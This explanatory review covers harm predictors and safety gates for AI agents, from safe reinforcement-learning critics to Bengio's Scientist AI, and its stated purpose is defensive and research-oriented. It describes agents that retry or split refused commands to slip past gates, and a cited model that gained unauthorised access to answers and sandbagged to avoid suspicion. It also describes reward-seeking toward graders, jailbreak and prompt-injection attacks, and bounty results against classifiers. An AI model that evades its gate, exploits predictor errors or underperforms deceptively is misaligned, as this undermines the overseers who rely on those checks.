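Gao and colleagues found that the critics in two standard methods consistently underestimated the true cost during training, across several simulated environments. The first method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), keeps each new policy close to the last one. The second, PID Lagrangian, steadies the multiplier with techniques from control engineering. The researchers measured the true cost by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaging the results.

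Wu and colleagues found that SAC-Lag, a method that also learns from actions chosen by earlier policies, severely underestimated harm and frequently led to violations. Reusing old data reduces how much the agent must interact with the environment, but it gives the critic fewer examples of the actions that the current policy prefers. The critic therefore makes larger errors on those actions, which leaves more error to exploit when actions are selected for low predicted harm.

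These results show that underestimation and violations occur together, but not that one causes the other. Wu and colleagues also tested their agent without the correction. It violated the limit much more often, and on two tasks in which a simulated robot must press the right button while avoiding hazards, it never learned a policy that met the limit. This still doesn't establish that underestimation caused the violations, because a more pessimistic critic would probably reduce violations even if the original critic had been unbiased.

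Gao and colleagues replaced their targeted correction with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 added to the cost. The constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3, so the benefit does not come from pessimism alone. Adding a constant to every action makes the agent look more dangerous overall but does little to change which action has the lowest estimated cost. A correction has to raise the estimates for actions whose cost is underestimated, relative to the others.

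### Raising the estimates of preferred actions

The conservative safety critic that Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed in 2020 does this through its training objective. In simplified form, the critic minimises:

α × {E[Q_C] over recorded actions − E[Q_C] over the policy's actions} + ½ × E[(Q_C − target)²]

The last term is ordinary learning from experience. The first, scaled by α, lowers the harm estimates for actions in the recorded data and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose. These adjustments cancel where the two sets of actions are the same, so the critic raises its estimates most for actions that the policy favours without much evidence.

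In five simulated robot domains, including a four-legged robot learning to walk without falling, this critic reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Task reward was similar or better. Stricter limits on the failure probability reduced failures further but slowed learning. Some failures remained even with a limit of zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. It learns to predict failures only from failures that have already happened, so it can't prevent the first ones.

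Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the new policy's failure probability after each update:

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted probability, ζ is sampling error, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates, δ limits how much the policy may change, and ε is the largest average change in cost that the new policy causes at any state. Overestimation helps because it lowers the bound, but the last term can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the values that Gao and colleagues use in their experiments, it equals about 1,400 × ε. An ε of 0.001 therefore adds 1.4 to the bound, although a probability can't exceed 1. Unless the overestimate is large enough to cancel this term, the bound doesn't limit how often the robot can fail.

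Pessimism can also greatly reduce reward. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested agents that learn only from a fixed dataset. CPQ, one of the existing methods they tested, assigns high costs to actions unlike those in the data. The table compares CPQ with their own method on four simulated robots that must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. A cost above 1 breaks the limit.

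| Robot | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | Guo and colleagues' reward | Guo and colleagues' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71 | 14.7 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

CPQ stayed within the limit on three robots, but on two of those it earned very little reward. On the fourth it went almost fifteen times over the limit, so its pessimism did not guarantee safety either. Guo and colleagues combine a pessimistic critic with a policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour, and this closeness may explain much of their better result.

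### Upper bounds from several critics

Another remedy trains several critics and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues replace the single estimate with an upper confidence bound:

Q_UCB(s, a) = mean of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation

If five critics predict 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.14. With k = 2, the bound is 0.4 + 2 × 0.14 = 0.68. Guo and colleagues use the same formula to decide what their agent optimises. The agent pursues reward when the bound is well below the harm limit, reduces harm when the bound is well above it, and balances the two in between.

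Wu and colleagues found in their experiments that a larger k generally reduced violations, but too large a k limited reward. They therefore combined a modest k with an extra penalty on the squared distance from the limit, which steadies training near the limit. As the policy settles, the critics train on more examples of its actions and disagree less, so the bound becomes less pessimistic. The combined method needed far fewer samples than standard methods to meet the limits.

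The method was also tested on a real advertising platform, where an automated policy bids on behalf of advertisers who each set a target return. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, the method missed advertisers' targets 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. It also generated more than twice the payments of the best alternative, so greater safety did not reduce reward here. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the upper bound from that of the extra penalty.

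The bound depends on the critics making different errors. Wu and colleagues' critics share an architecture and a dataset, and differ only in their random starting weights. If all five predict a harm of 0.25 for an action whose actual harm is 1.0, their standard deviation is zero and the bound is 0.25 for any k. An agent looking for a low bound makes this worse, because it will favour actions on which the critics agree, including those on which they are all wrong.

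To see how much this matters, suppose the gate has two critics and uses the higher of their predictions for each of the 100 actions in the first example. The agent picks the action whose higher prediction is lowest.

| Predictor | Average prediction for the chosen action | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Two critics, error correlation 0.9 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Two critics, independent errors | 0.57 | 1.0 |

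A second critic adds almost nothing if its errors are highly correlated with the first critic's. Even if the errors are independent, the chosen action still looks much safer than it is. When Gao and colleagues used the higher of two critics' harm estimates on two navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the networks.

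Adding more critics of the same kind may not help much. Wu and colleagues found that larger ensembles generally reduced cost, but that performance was not very sensitive to ensemble size. On one of the button tasks, the bound failed to overestimate the true cost early in training, which they attribute to how rarely costs occur in that task. When all the critics have been trained on few accidents, they can easily all predict that there is no danger.

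### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' own remedy, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), does not depend on disagreement. The agent stores recently visited states in which it incurred a cost. When it enters a new state, it finds the ten most similar states in memory and calculates an extra, "intrinsic" cost:

c_I = √Σ K, where K = 0.001 / (squared distance + 0.001)

An identical state contributes 1 to the sum, and a state at distance 0.1 contributes 0.09. Ten identical memories therefore give an intrinsic cost of 3.2, and ten at distance 0.1 give 0.95, before the method rescales the values. The critic adds the result to the cost it observed, c_E, in its learning target:

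target = c_E + βc_I + γE[Q_C(s′, a′)]

The weight β changes with the critic's measured error. It rises when the critic underestimates the costs the agent incurs and falls when the critic overestimates them. This should prevent the critic from becoming permanently pessimistic.

The tests of MICE covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six random seeds for each method. MICE kept the running robots within the limit throughout training and greatly reduced violations in navigation. Its reward was similar to or higher than that of the alternatives that met the limit. One alternative got more reward on a running task, but broke the speed limit to do so. The critic's error also moved close to zero, which is the most direct evidence that MICE corrects the underestimate.

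The proof that MICE's estimates converge to the correct values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the catastrophic ones, which is awkward for a safety method. It also assumes that β fades to zero, so it applies to the critic after the correction has gone.

The memory avoids one weakness of an ensemble, because it can raise an estimate even where several critics would all give a low one. But it holds only dangers that the agent has already met and the environment has labelled as harmful. In the experiments, the environment labelled harm without error. If nobody notices that a deletion destroyed another team's files, neither the critic nor the memory learns from it. For domains where visiting unsafe states is too damaging, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data, which seems the only sensible option for an agent working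 on real systems.

### Retries by a language-model agent

A language-model agent behind a gate can search in the same way without training, by trying variants of an action the gate has refused. At a 17% miss rate, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 43%, but only if the attempts are independent.

A predictor will probably block every version of the command if it recognises the target as a production database, but may allow every version if it never received the rule protecting that target. Yang and colleagues' repeated tests showed that chance also has some effect on the result.

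The table shows the effect of correlation between verdicts on different attempts at the same goal. The middle column assumes that the chance of a miss varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a standard model for such variation.

| Attempts | Same verdict every time | Correlation 0.5 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 17% | 28% | 43% |
| 20 | 17% | 47% | 98% |

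The independent column is not a true upper limit, because agents can learn from refusals. An agent notified that its command affects too many files can learn to split the deletion into smaller ones. This may be an improvement or may only make the same damage harder to recognise, and the notice helps the agent do either. Limiting repeated refusals reduces the number of attempts but not how much the agent learns from each refusal.

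The risk depends more on what the agent does after a refusal than on how many attempts it makes. Suppose each new proposal is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and the gate allows 17% of dangerous proposals and 99.6% of harmless ones. If the agent continues until a proposal passes, the action that runs is dangerous about 15% of the time (0.17 / (0.17 + 0.996)). If the agent keeps pursuing the dangerous goal and its attempts are independent, a dangerous action will almost certainly run eventually. Developers should therefore measure how often a refused task ends in harm, as well as the miss rate for each action.

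### Harm predictors as training signals

Developers can also use a harm predictor during training, by subtracting predicted harm from the agent's reward. The agent tries many actions during training, and each time the predictor underestimates the harm of a dangerous but rewarding one, the agent becomes more likely to choose it again. An error can therefore have a more lasting effect in training than at the gate, where it lets through a single action.

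This can happen even when the agent has no concept of the predictor, as with the simulated robots above. A language model may have such a concept, and could deliberately choose actions it expects the predictor to reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 model. The paper defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader can be a scoring system in training or a monitor in deployment, so a gate's harm predictor could count as one.

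Telling the model in its prompt what the grader wants is a poor test, because the model may recognise the test. The researchers instead trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another party, for example the users, preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in behaviour:

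grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

The opposing party is essential to the design. Without it, a model might adopt the grader's style by treating the grader's preferences as those of users.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for capability, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Preferences among the other three parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

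The rise might have occurred because later checkpoints recalled the documents better. The small changes among the other parties don't rule this out, because a model that favoured neither users nor leadership would show no gap however well it recalled their preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately, and found that none accounted for the rise.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

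| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The right-hand column is encouraging for anyone who trains with an accurate predictor, because the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The left-hand column shows the danger when the grader rewards the wrong thing. If the same tendency applies to harm predictors, further training would make an agent safer where the predictor is right but more dangerous where it is wrong.

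That is an inference, because the study did not use a harm predictor as a training signal. The graders' preferences were fictional, the documents described situations much like the honesty test, and the checkpoints came from a run without the safety training that a released model would receive. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their results make it plausible that reinforcement learning teaches a model to follow its grader, but do not measure how much harm would result from using a predictor with a given miss rate.

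Similar behaviour also seems to occur outside the experiment. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A predictor that judged only the submission would probably not have flagged it.

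Højmark and colleagues warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, that finding such cases and penalising them in further training may change only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. Training on cases where the predictor is correct cannot separate an agent that avoids harm from one that avoids predicted harm, because the two behave identically in those cases.

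A developer can still look for the difference by checking where the predictor is wrong. Gao and colleagues checked their critics by comparing estimated cost with the cost that followed. The same check works for language-model agents if people label a random sample of actions without seeing the predictor's scores. The developer should sample separately from actions from before the agent trained against the predictor, its new proposals, and the actions that pass the gate. If the predictor is calibrated on the old actions but underestimates harm in the new proposals, training has probably taught the agent to exploit the predictor's errors. If it is calibrated on the new proposals but underestimates harm in those that pass, the underestimate comes from selection at the gate.

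## Putting an upper bound on harm under uncertainty

A gate usually compares its best estimate of an action's harm with a threshold. It could instead use the highest harm that the evidence leaves plausible, so that an action runs only if it looks safe under every plausible account of its effects. Upper confidence bounds from several cost critics work roughly this way, but they lose their safety margin when all the critics make the same mistake. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed a different bound and proved conditions under which it holds.

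### The highest plausible harm

In their framework, a theory is a complete account of how the world produces observations, including how likely each action is to cause harm. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ). After some data D, Bayes' rule gives its posterior probability:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

The last factor is the probability that the theory gave to the data. One theory is true, but nobody knows which.

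Suppose a predictor has three theories about the March exports. They were equally likely at first, and the data so far have given them these posteriors:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm from the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A: every matching file belongs to the user | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| B: one file in ten belongs to another team | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C: half the files belong to another team, which still uses them | 0.05 | 0.90 |

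The best estimate of the probability of harm is the average weighted by the posteriors, 0.007 + 0.05 + 0.045, or about 0.10. A gate with a threshold of 0.15 would allow the deletion, even though it has a 90% chance of causing harm if C is true.

For the cautious bound, the predictor sorts the theories from most to least probable and keeps the nth theory if:

P(τₙ | D) ≥ α × [P(τ₁ | D) + … + P(τₙ | D)]

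The bound is the highest harm that any of these theories predicts. A smaller α keeps more theories. Here A always stays. B has 0.25 of the 0.95 accumulated so far, or 26%, and C has 5% of the total. With α = 0.2, the predictor keeps A and B, so the bound is 0.20. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three, so the bound is 0.90. The gate blocks the deletion with either value of α.

New evidence can lower the bound. Suppose the gate looks up the owners of ten files chosen at random, and all ten belong to the user. The chance of that was 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, under B and 0.1% under C. The posterior of C falls below 0.001, so even with α = 0.04 the bound drops from 0.90 to 0.20. A complete list of owners would also rule out B and leave a bound of 0.01. When the bound is far above the best estimate, looking up a fact before blocking anything is probably worthwhile.

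### Why the bound holds

Proposition 4.5 in the 2024 paper guarantees that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound for any action at any step.

The proof limits how far data can lower the posterior of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by this posterior does not increase on average as data arrive. Its chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ, just as a gambler playing fair games has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than this bound, the true theory always stays in the set, because the sum in square brackets is at most 1. The highest harm in the set is then at least the true harm.

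This condition is demanding. In the example, the true theory had a prior of 1/3, so with α = 0.04 the guarantee holds with a probability of just under 88%. With α = 0.2, that falls to 40%. A 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.017. With a million theories with equal priors, α would have to be below 0.00000005, and the predictor would have to keep almost any theory that the data had not practically refuted.

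Someone who trusted the prior would put the chance that A or B is true at 95%, well above 40%. The proposition still gives a stronger guarantee, because it holds whichever theory is true and covers the whole sequence of decisions. A developer who is sure of the prior and the losses doesn't need the bound, since blocking on the average already minimises expected loss. The bound is for cases where the true theory may currently have little support.

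A simpler version of the bound applies when observations are independent and there is enough data. It uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. In the example, this product is 0.05 for B and 0.045 for C, so the bound is B's predicted harm, 0.20. But the result does not specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it has learned affects its actions and therefore what it observes next.

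### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried both versions in a small game based on the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms had a known set of up to ten features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list, and each reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

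An episode lasted up to 25 steps. If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, which counted as a death. The researchers set the limit at the average reward they expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. An arm whose average reward was exactly at the limit would explode half the time. They meant this to model cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

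Every possible hidden list counts as a theory, which makes 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start. The truth was certain to be among them. The agent favoured arms with higher expected rewards, and a guardrail removed any arm whose estimated harm exceeded a threshold. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

| Harm estimate | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| True probability of harm | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
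| Average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds; frequent deaths at higher ones, with generally less reward than the first guardrail |
| Highest in the plausible set | With α near 0, few deaths and little reward; with α near 1, frequent deaths |
| Theory with the highest posterior × harm | Much like the plausible set with a low α |

The first guardrail had perfect knowledge, which no real gate has, and still let the agent die often at a threshold of 0.1. As the paper points out, a risk of 0.1 at every step compounds to 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, over 25 steps. Keeping the total to 5% requires a limit of about 0.2% per step, or about 0.026% per action in a coding session with 200 risky actions. A developer should therefore decide how much risk a whole task may carry and derive the per-action threshold from that.

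The cautious bound did disappointingly in the comparison between the second and third guardrails. With middling values of α, the plausible set did about as well as the plain average, and sometimes had both more deaths and less reward. With a low α, it prevented deaths mainly by rejecting almost everything, but the guarantee holds only when α is low. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001.

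The researchers also let an agent choose arms at random, with no guardrail and no deaths, to check how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theory guaranteed. But the good overall figure came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low when α was large. Anyone testing such a bound should therefore check it separately on dangerous actions.

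### From a game to a real gate

Outside the game, the list of theories may not include the true one. Suppose the real danger in deleting the exports is that a nightly billing job reads them. If no theory includes that job, the bound can be far too low at any α. Bengio and colleagues hope that partial theories could eventually replace complete ones, much as people facing a risky decision imagine what could go wrong.

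The predictor also has to approximate the posteriors, and the bound is more sensitive to errors in them than the average is. Suppose it gives theory C a posterior of 0.03 instead of 0.05. The average falls only from 0.10 to about 0.09. But if α = 0.04, C drops out of the plausible set and the bound falls from 0.90 to 0.20. The paper suggests training a neural network to estimate the posteriors quickly, but acknowledges that finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posteriors.

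Overcaution is another open problem. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A gate can make this worse by blocking the actions that would refute those theories. For example, a gate that blocks every bulk deletion collects no evidence that some are safe. The bandit was easier here because its arms shared features, so the agent could learn about a blocked arm by playing another. For real agents, Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

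Incomplete records of harm can mislead the predictor too. The label "harm" could mark actual harm or only recorded harm, and no data can distinguish these two theories while the records are accurate. If a destructive deletion then goes unrecorded, the evidence shifts towards the second theory, under which the deletion doesn't count as harm. A small enough α will probably keep both theories in the set until the first such failure. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the gate can block the first attempt at it. This protection does not help a developer whose records already omit misses that nobody noticed.

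Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". Their proof covers exact posteriors but not a neural network's estimates of them when an agent is searching for the network's mistakes.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025 to build a predictor of this kind, which he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. This applies the same caution to ambiguous wording. If a user asks an agent to delete "stale" files, "stale" could mean unused for a month or for a year, and deleting a file unused for two months would violate the second reading.

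The harm predictor might also have goals of its own. A model trained to imitate people or win their approval might underestimate the harm of actions that serve such a goal. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), argues that a different kind of training would make this very unlikely.

The predictor's training data separate claims from facts. For example, a statement by the Flat Earth Society is recorded as something the society said, and the predictor has to explain why the society said it. A gate can then query the predictor about whether a deletion will cause harm, rather than what a person would say about the deletion. Likewise, if an agent says the user approved a deletion, the predictor would treat that only as the agent's claim. Anthropic instead removes such statements by the agent from its classifier's input.

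Training also rewards the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone acts on its predictions. The paper calls this consequence invariance. The predictor can still forecast the consequences of an action, but developers may not select it for bringing about the consequences they prefer. This rules out some ordinary engineering practices, such as deploying three versions of a gate and keeping the one followed by the fewest incidents. The team could still record the incidents as data for a later training run.

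The guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm H if the system releases an answer with its probability if the system withholds it:

excess = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]

If the excess reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. The same comparison works for an agent's action if there is a safe default, such as leaving the files alone. It does not suit a moving car, because doing nothing is also dangerous there.

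The guardrail subtracts the risk that exists anyway, so harm that was likely to happen regardless doesn't count against an action. But log-odds reflect relative changes in the odds. An action has an excess of 2.3 whether it raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, from 50% to 91%, or from one in a million to one in 100,000, although the last increase adds only about 1/45,000 as much expected harm as the second. Sensitivity to such small increases is useful when H is a catastrophe. For everyday damage, a developer who wants to weigh blocked actions against harms would need to convert the figures back into probabilities.

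Limiting the risk from each answer does not limit the total risk, as the bandit example showed. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that, even with an ideal predictor, the risks from many individually acceptable answers will not add up to an unacceptable total.

### The claim that dangerous predictors are rare

The paper calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit. Its main theorem is:

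P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how poorly they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is a short sum once C is assumed to be finite. The more substantial part is the argument that R and C are both small, though the researchers acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

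They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates, or a few very large ones. Their example is a chatbot that gradually causes severe mental-health harm to 100 users, where the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

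But the estimate depends heavily on whether the errors are close to independent. A predictor that wrongly treats growing emotional dependence as harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one predictor in 100 had that misconception, about one in 100 would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their estimate can break down if predictors can make the harmful errors with little penalty in training, but reply that such a pattern would usually conflict with other things the predictor has to get right, so training would penalise it. This reply is persuasive for an elaborate deception, but much less so for a simple misconception that few training examples contradict.

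The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal about which predictors would cause harm, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident. The researchers propose training many predictors from different random starting points, then searching for dangerous ones among those that fit the data about equally well. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

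### Honest mistakes and separately trained agents

The safety argument does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or compute. It also does not cover deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the predictor, or groups of interacting predictors. It measures safety against the ideal posterior, not the world, so a predictor can match that posterior perfectly and still miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it.

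For someone building a gate today, those exclusions cover most of the known failures. Claude Code's classifier misread consent, and several gates approved actions because they had never received the relevant rule. Neither failure requires a predictor with hidden goals. The theorem also doesn't cover a mistaken deletion, because a single wrong approval can cause it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) quotes one of LawZero's directors calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The same statement excludes one-off honest mistakes.

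An honest predictor could still help with missing rules. If it is uncertain whose files the user meant, it should also be uncertain whether the user agreed to the deletion, and that should raise its estimate of harm. This benefit depends on the predictor being accurate, and the paper's case for accuracy assumes that data and compute can grow without limit. The predictor might also fail to express something it has learned. In a talk on this problem, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. A gate that relies on the predictor could still miss a danger if the predictor withholds what it has learned about it.

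The question about loopholes from 2024 also remains. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio said that an agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn to propose actions that the guardrail misjudges. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. He suggested two remedies:

- The predictor estimates how reliable each of its answers is, and the gate rejects actions that it cannot judge reliably.
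- Developers train the agent and the guardrail together, and keep the agent from optimising in areas where the guardrail is uncertain.

The first remedy does not help with errors the predictor makes with high confidence. The second is unavailable to a company that puts a guardrail around someone else's agent, which is the first use LawZero plans. The danger is smaller if the agent has never trained against the guardrail and learns little from its refusals.

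*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong about the earlier proposal, argues that a system that only observes can't learn what causes what unless it makes causal assumptions. This matters for a gate that learns from records of past deletions. People mostly delete files they have good reason to think are safe to delete, so the records make deletion look safer than it is when a careless agent does it. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to make, for example that causes precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The 2026 paper builds in causal models and has the predictor estimate what would happen if the system intervened. Experiments are needed to show whether the predictor can learn those effects accurately.

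Few experiments exist so far. LawZero's list of research in late November 2026 included theory and a study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, but no test of a guardrail. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that month, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. LawZero reports a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany.

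The first version may lack the theorem's guarantee. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee requires training a model from scratch rather than adapting an existing one, and that an early prototype would probably not meet all the conditions. Without the guarantee, a developer would have to measure the prototype's misses and false blocks, as with any other harm predictor.

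## Testing the predictor against deliberate evasion

A measured miss rate is an average over the cases in a test, but an attacker does not draw cases at random. Let A be the set of inputs that would get the attacker what they want, and m(x) the chance that the predictor allows input x. Then:

average miss rate = mean of m(x) over the test cases

attacker's miss rate = highest m(x) that the attacker can find in A

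Suppose the predictor always allows one in 10,000 of the inputs in A and always blocks the rest. A test that samples A evenly gives a miss rate of 0.01%. An attacker who guesses blindly needs about 10,000 attempts to find an input that the predictor allows, and one who learns from refusals needs fewer. The attacker can then reuse that input successfully every time until somebody changes the gate.

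A predictor's score can fall sharply on unfamiliar test cases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on 145 new ones. Young suspects that the guards had been trained on the public prompts, though the new prompts may also have been harder. A version of Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 percentage points, but it was also one of two models that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of returning a verdict. Nobody had tuned the new prompts to defeat a particular guard, so a determined attacker would probably evade the guards more often.

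### Users, planted text and the agent itself

A user may disguise a harmful request (a jailbreak), an outsider may plant text that redirects the agent (prompt injection), or the agent may search for a proposal that the gate will approve. These need separate tests because different parts of the predictor's input are trustworthy in each case.

| Who works against the gate | What the predictor can still rely on | What a test should vary |
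|---|---|---|
| The user | Fixed rules, but not the user's stated purpose | The request |
| An outsider who plants text | The user's request | Files, web pages and tool outputs |
| The agent | The user's request and facts looked up by other software | The agent's proposals, including those after a refusal |

Checking whether an action matches the user's request, as Claude Code and Chrome do, hardly helps against a malicious user, because that user asked for the harmful action.

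Evidence is scarcest for agents that seek a reviewer's approval. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI monitors for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, and that the limit on repeated refusals is partly meant to discourage such attempts. They do not say how often these occur.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test replays attacks collected earlier. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

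In the automated attacks, a program proposes inputs, scores them and uses the best to propose the next batch. Over 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. Against two defences designed for prompt injection, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive automated attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The contestants found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other.

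At least six of the 12 defences change the guarded model or its instructions instead of adding a predictor, so the 90% figure does not estimate how well a gate would perform. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken rather than how much computing power that would take.

An attacker can have one of three levels of access to a predictor: everything inside the model, only its output scores, or only its final answer. For a gate, these levels differ mainly in how much the attacker can practice. An attacker who can download the predictor can try millions of inputs on their own computer without reaching a limit on refusals. One who sees only "allowed" or "blocked" learns much less from each attempt. Codex's reviewer also returns a reason with each refusal, which gives an attacker more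 information.

The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks persists in recent models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds, so testing only fixed disguises would have made both models look nearly unbreakable. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and counted an attack as successful only if four of five judge models agreed, instead of two of three.

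### Constitutional Classifiers

Few harm predictors have faced as much published adaptive testing as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard a chatbot, not an agent, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how they are trained. Developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, a language model generates examples of both, and the classifiers learn from these examples. In the 2025 design, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the chatbot wrote it.

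Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a domain. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a prototype system to answer ten such questions. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. This was a demanding adaptive test because the participants knew the system's design and most could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a usable product.

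A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and did well against attacks that used techniques left out of its training. The bounty hunters tested only the earlier version, which was too strict to use, so the evidence for the usable version came from automated attacks.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had got through all eight.

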